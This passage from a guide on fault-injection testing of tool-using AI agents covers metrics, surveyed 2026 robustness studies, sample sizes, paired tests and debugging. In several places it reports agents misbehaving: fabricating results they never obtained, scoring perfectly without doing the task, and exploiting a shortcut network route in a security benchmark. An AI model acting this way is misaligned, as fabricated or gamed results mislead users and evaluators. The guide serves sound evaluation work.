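Whenever the developers found a loophole, they closed it, wrote a test for it, and added it to the exploit script. If a later change reopens the loophole, that script's score rises and the environment fails its own check. The scripts also provide baselines for the models' scores. A set of simple rules scored 0.764, higher than the 0.700 average of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the seven models.

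### Measures for the agent

A single success rate can't distinguish an agent that recovers from faults from one that reports them honestly or one that makes things up. These seven measures can:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Success without faults | Share of fault-free runs that end with the right records and a true report |
| Success with faults | The same share, on the same tasks, with faults switched on |
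| Invalid-call rate | Share of all calls that break the schema or the service's rules, counted before any repair |
| Correct recovery | Of the solvable runs in which the agent met a fault, the share in which it finished the task |
| Fabrication | Of all runs in which the agent met a fault, the share in which it asserted a result it never obtained |
| Honest failure | Of the same runs, the share in which the task stayed undone and the agent accurately said so |
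| Needless retries | Repeats per run of a call that had already visibly succeeded, or that the service had refused for good |

The team should count honest failures on impossible tasks separately from those on solvable tasks, because honest failure is the right result only when the agent could not have completed the task. For tools that move money, the team should also count duplicate payments. The mock's lists of injected faults and completed refunds provide most of the data for these counts.

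Average success rates can also hide inconsistency. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. In their tests, GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of the shop tasks.

### Faults the agent hasn't trained on

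An agent can learn to handle the specific faults it saw in training without learning to handle faults in general. A test that repeats the training faults, as NoisyAgent's largely did, can't show which of these the agent has learned.

The builder should keep some faults out of training and save them for the test, including at least one explicit and one silent type. The refund agent could train on timeouts, rate limits and truncated lists, then face dropped connections and stale balances in the test. New wording for familiar errors is also worth testing, because an agent may have memorised "Request timed out" as a cue to retry. Familiar faults in unfamiliar tools, such as a hotel booking that times out, are worth testing too.

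Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on five tasks and tested it on others, where its average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373. The training clearly carried over to the other tasks, although the trained model still did worse than the script that ships everything.

### What four broad tests found

Four studies from 2026 tested finished models on a range of faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues) based its mix of faults on bug reports. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues) included performance under faults among twelve measures of reliability. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia) replayed recorded runs with one tool reply changed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta) varied both the faults and the wording of the tasks.

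| Study | Models | Tasks | Result with faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | 25 | Average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 airline tasks and 165 general questions | Most models did almost as well as without faults |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 20 | 94% to 99% success, depending on the fault |
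| Mazumder and Lia | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini | 120 | 77 to 105 tasks passed |

None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026, and the two in *ReliabilityBench* are several generations old. The exact scores are therefore out of date, but the reasons they differ so much still matter for test design.

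#### Why the results disagree

Rabanser and colleagues gave each call a 20% chance of a fault. Of these faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits, 15% network errors, 5% truncated replies, 3% malformed replies and 2% empty replies. The first four types, which made up 90% of the faults, are plain errors, which agents usually notice.

The agents may also have seen few faults. In the published pseudocode, the test program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If the experiments followed that code, only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls returned a fault to the agent. In a task with ten calls, the agent would see no faults in about four runs out of five. A near-perfect score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent handles faults.

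Iannillo and colleagues sorted 57,240 discussion threads from open-source tool projects and copied the mix of failures they found, 91% of which were permanent. People rarely report faults that clear by themselves, so the threads probably overrepresent permanent ones, and the researchers call the mix a stress test. A permanent fault can also make a task impossible, so even a perfect agent would lose marks.

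In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to create difficult faults that leave tasks solvable. They had a language model disturb tool replies and user messages, and tuned its prompt to cause as much trouble as possible for a strong agent. They then used the same prompt to test 24 models, whose success rates fell by about a fifth on average. With faulty tools, GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-bench fell from 81% to 61%.

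#### Silent faults again

AgentCheck tests agents on ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with failed tools, such as timeouts and denied permissions, and 92% of those with security attacks. They passed only 48% of the scenarios with bad data (stale values, contradictions, answers to the wrong question and empty results).

In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of 1.43 billion. Mazumder and Lia tested five configurations, including two setups of Gemini. Three of the five reported the old figure as current, even though the tool's reply included the year.

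Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that outright tool failures did more damage than any other tool fault. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks grade agents differently. AgentCheck passes an agent that honestly reports a timeout, whereas AgentNoiseBench requires the agent to finish the task.

Mazumder and Lia also tried fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. A program that retried failed calls raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but did not help with stale data. It also fixed all ten cases of denied permission, but only because of a limit in the test. The injector breaks a single call, so a retry succeeds, whereas a real service would normally refuse again.

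#### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that the larger of two models tolerated faults better. That is weaker than their conclusion that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". Under faults, the 120-billion-parameter model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the 20-billion-parameter model, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest advantage. The larger model was also barely better without faults, so this pair was a poor test of whether capability helps.

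The larger model also encountered more faults, averaging 4.6 per run compared with 3.9 for the smaller one. In 12% of the runs with faults switched on, no fault occurred, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increases the average drop in score from 60% to 67%. Any report of results with faults should therefore include the number of faults the agents encountered.

Some runs without tool calls scored well. In one, the agent did a series of unit conversions from memory and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Working from memory may be harmless when converting miles to kilometres, but an agent that states an account balance without looking it up is fabricating it.

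### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose an agent passes 50% of 100 tasks before training and 60% of another 100 afterwards. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07

The 10-point gain is thus about 1.4 standard errors. By the usual rule of thumb, a gain of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks in each set, the standard error halves to 0.035 and the same gain is about 2.9 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

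Small samples can easily mislead. *ReliabilityBench* ranks rate limits as the most damaging fault because agents passed 93.75% of runs with them, compared with 96.25% for a mixture of faults. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is 75 passes against 77. Agents passed only four more runs with timeouts, the easiest fault, than with rate limits.

Repeating tasks doesn't fully make up for having too few of them. Sixteen attempts at each of 25 tasks give 400 runs, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so these runs provide less information than one attempt at each of 400 different tasks.

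Measuring the rate of rare mistakes takes even larger samples. If an agent makes no duplicate payments in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

### Pairing by task and seed

A better comparison is to run both agents on the same tasks with the same faults, then look only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the old and new agents pass the same 45 of 100 tasks and fail the same 35. The new agent alone passes 15, and the old one alone passes 5. The pass rates are again 60% for the new agent and 50% for the old one.

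If the agents were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so 100 paired tasks can provide decent evidence where 100 unpaired ones couldn't. This method, called McNemar's test, helps most when the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents.

Both agents also need the same fault seed, and the injector should determine each fault from the call itself, as the `draw` function for the refund mock does. Iannillo and colleagues used the same seeds for both models, but each fault also depended on the agent's earlier calls, so the two models could still receive different faults.

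Pairing also shows how much faults lower one agent's performance. Iannillo and colleagues compared each run with faults to a fault-free run of the same task and seed, and found that completion fell by 5.8 points for the larger model and 3.6 for the smaller one. Each drop was statistically significant, but the 2.2-point difference between them was not. A team that wants to claim one agent is more robust has to test that difference directly.

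### Environment bug or agent failure?

When a run fails, these checks help to find the cause:

1. Look for a crash in the model's connection or the test machine. If there was one, and it isn't on the list of injected faults, rerun the attempt. Without that list, a real timeout and an injected one look the same.
2. Run the good script on the same task with the same seed. If it fails too, the environment or the reference solution is probably wrong.
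3. Replay the agent's own calls on a fresh copy of the mock. If the replies differ, something is random or has survived from an earlier run.
4. Compare any refused calls with the real service's rules. The mock may have rejected a valid one.
5. Compare the grader's verdict with the mock's records and the agent's answer.

If all five checks find no problem, the agent probably caused the failure. The last check also matters when the agent passes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter, wrote no summary and got a perfect score, although the benchmark's validity check had marked the submission as invalid.

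The team should decide in advance which failures to rerun, because otherwise it will be tempted to rerun the embarrassing ones. Raghuvanshi and colleagues reran only attempts that failed because of the model's connection or the test machine. They kept the results of attempts in which the agent quit early or sat idle.

The harness can also affect whether an agent fails. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, τ-bench comes with several harnesses, and one ends the attempt when the agent writes broken JSON while another lets it continue. A comparison between two agents is therefore fair only if both use the same harness.

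Patterns across many tasks can reveal bugs that no single run does. Zhu and colleagues advise checking easy tasks that every agent fails, because they may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks, because they may have found a shortcut. In a security benchmark, they noticed that agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack. The agents could reach the target server directly from inside the test network, and success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed that route. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, instead made a good agent look worse than it was, because changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks.

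### Acceptance list

An environment is ready for training when:

- every bad script fails every task;
- a good script passes every solvable task, with and without faults, and correctly reports the impossible ones;
- the mock accepts the saved calls that the real service accepted;
- the same calls with the same seed produce the same replies and records;
- somebody has read a sample of both passes and failures.

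An agent is ready for a small, supervised trial on the real service when:

- its success without faults is no lower than before training;
- it recovers more often from faults it didn't train on, in a paired test with enough tasks;
- its rates of fabrication and invalid calls haven't risen;
- it made no duplicate payments, in a sample large enough to mean something;
- it still completes solvable tasks that begin with an error.

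A simple stub is good enough when nobody will use its replies to train or judge an agent. A fixed reply can also be fine in training if the real tool behaves that way, such as one that takes no arguments and returns the shop's opening hours. A tool that can refuse a call, change a record or lose a reply needs a proper mock.
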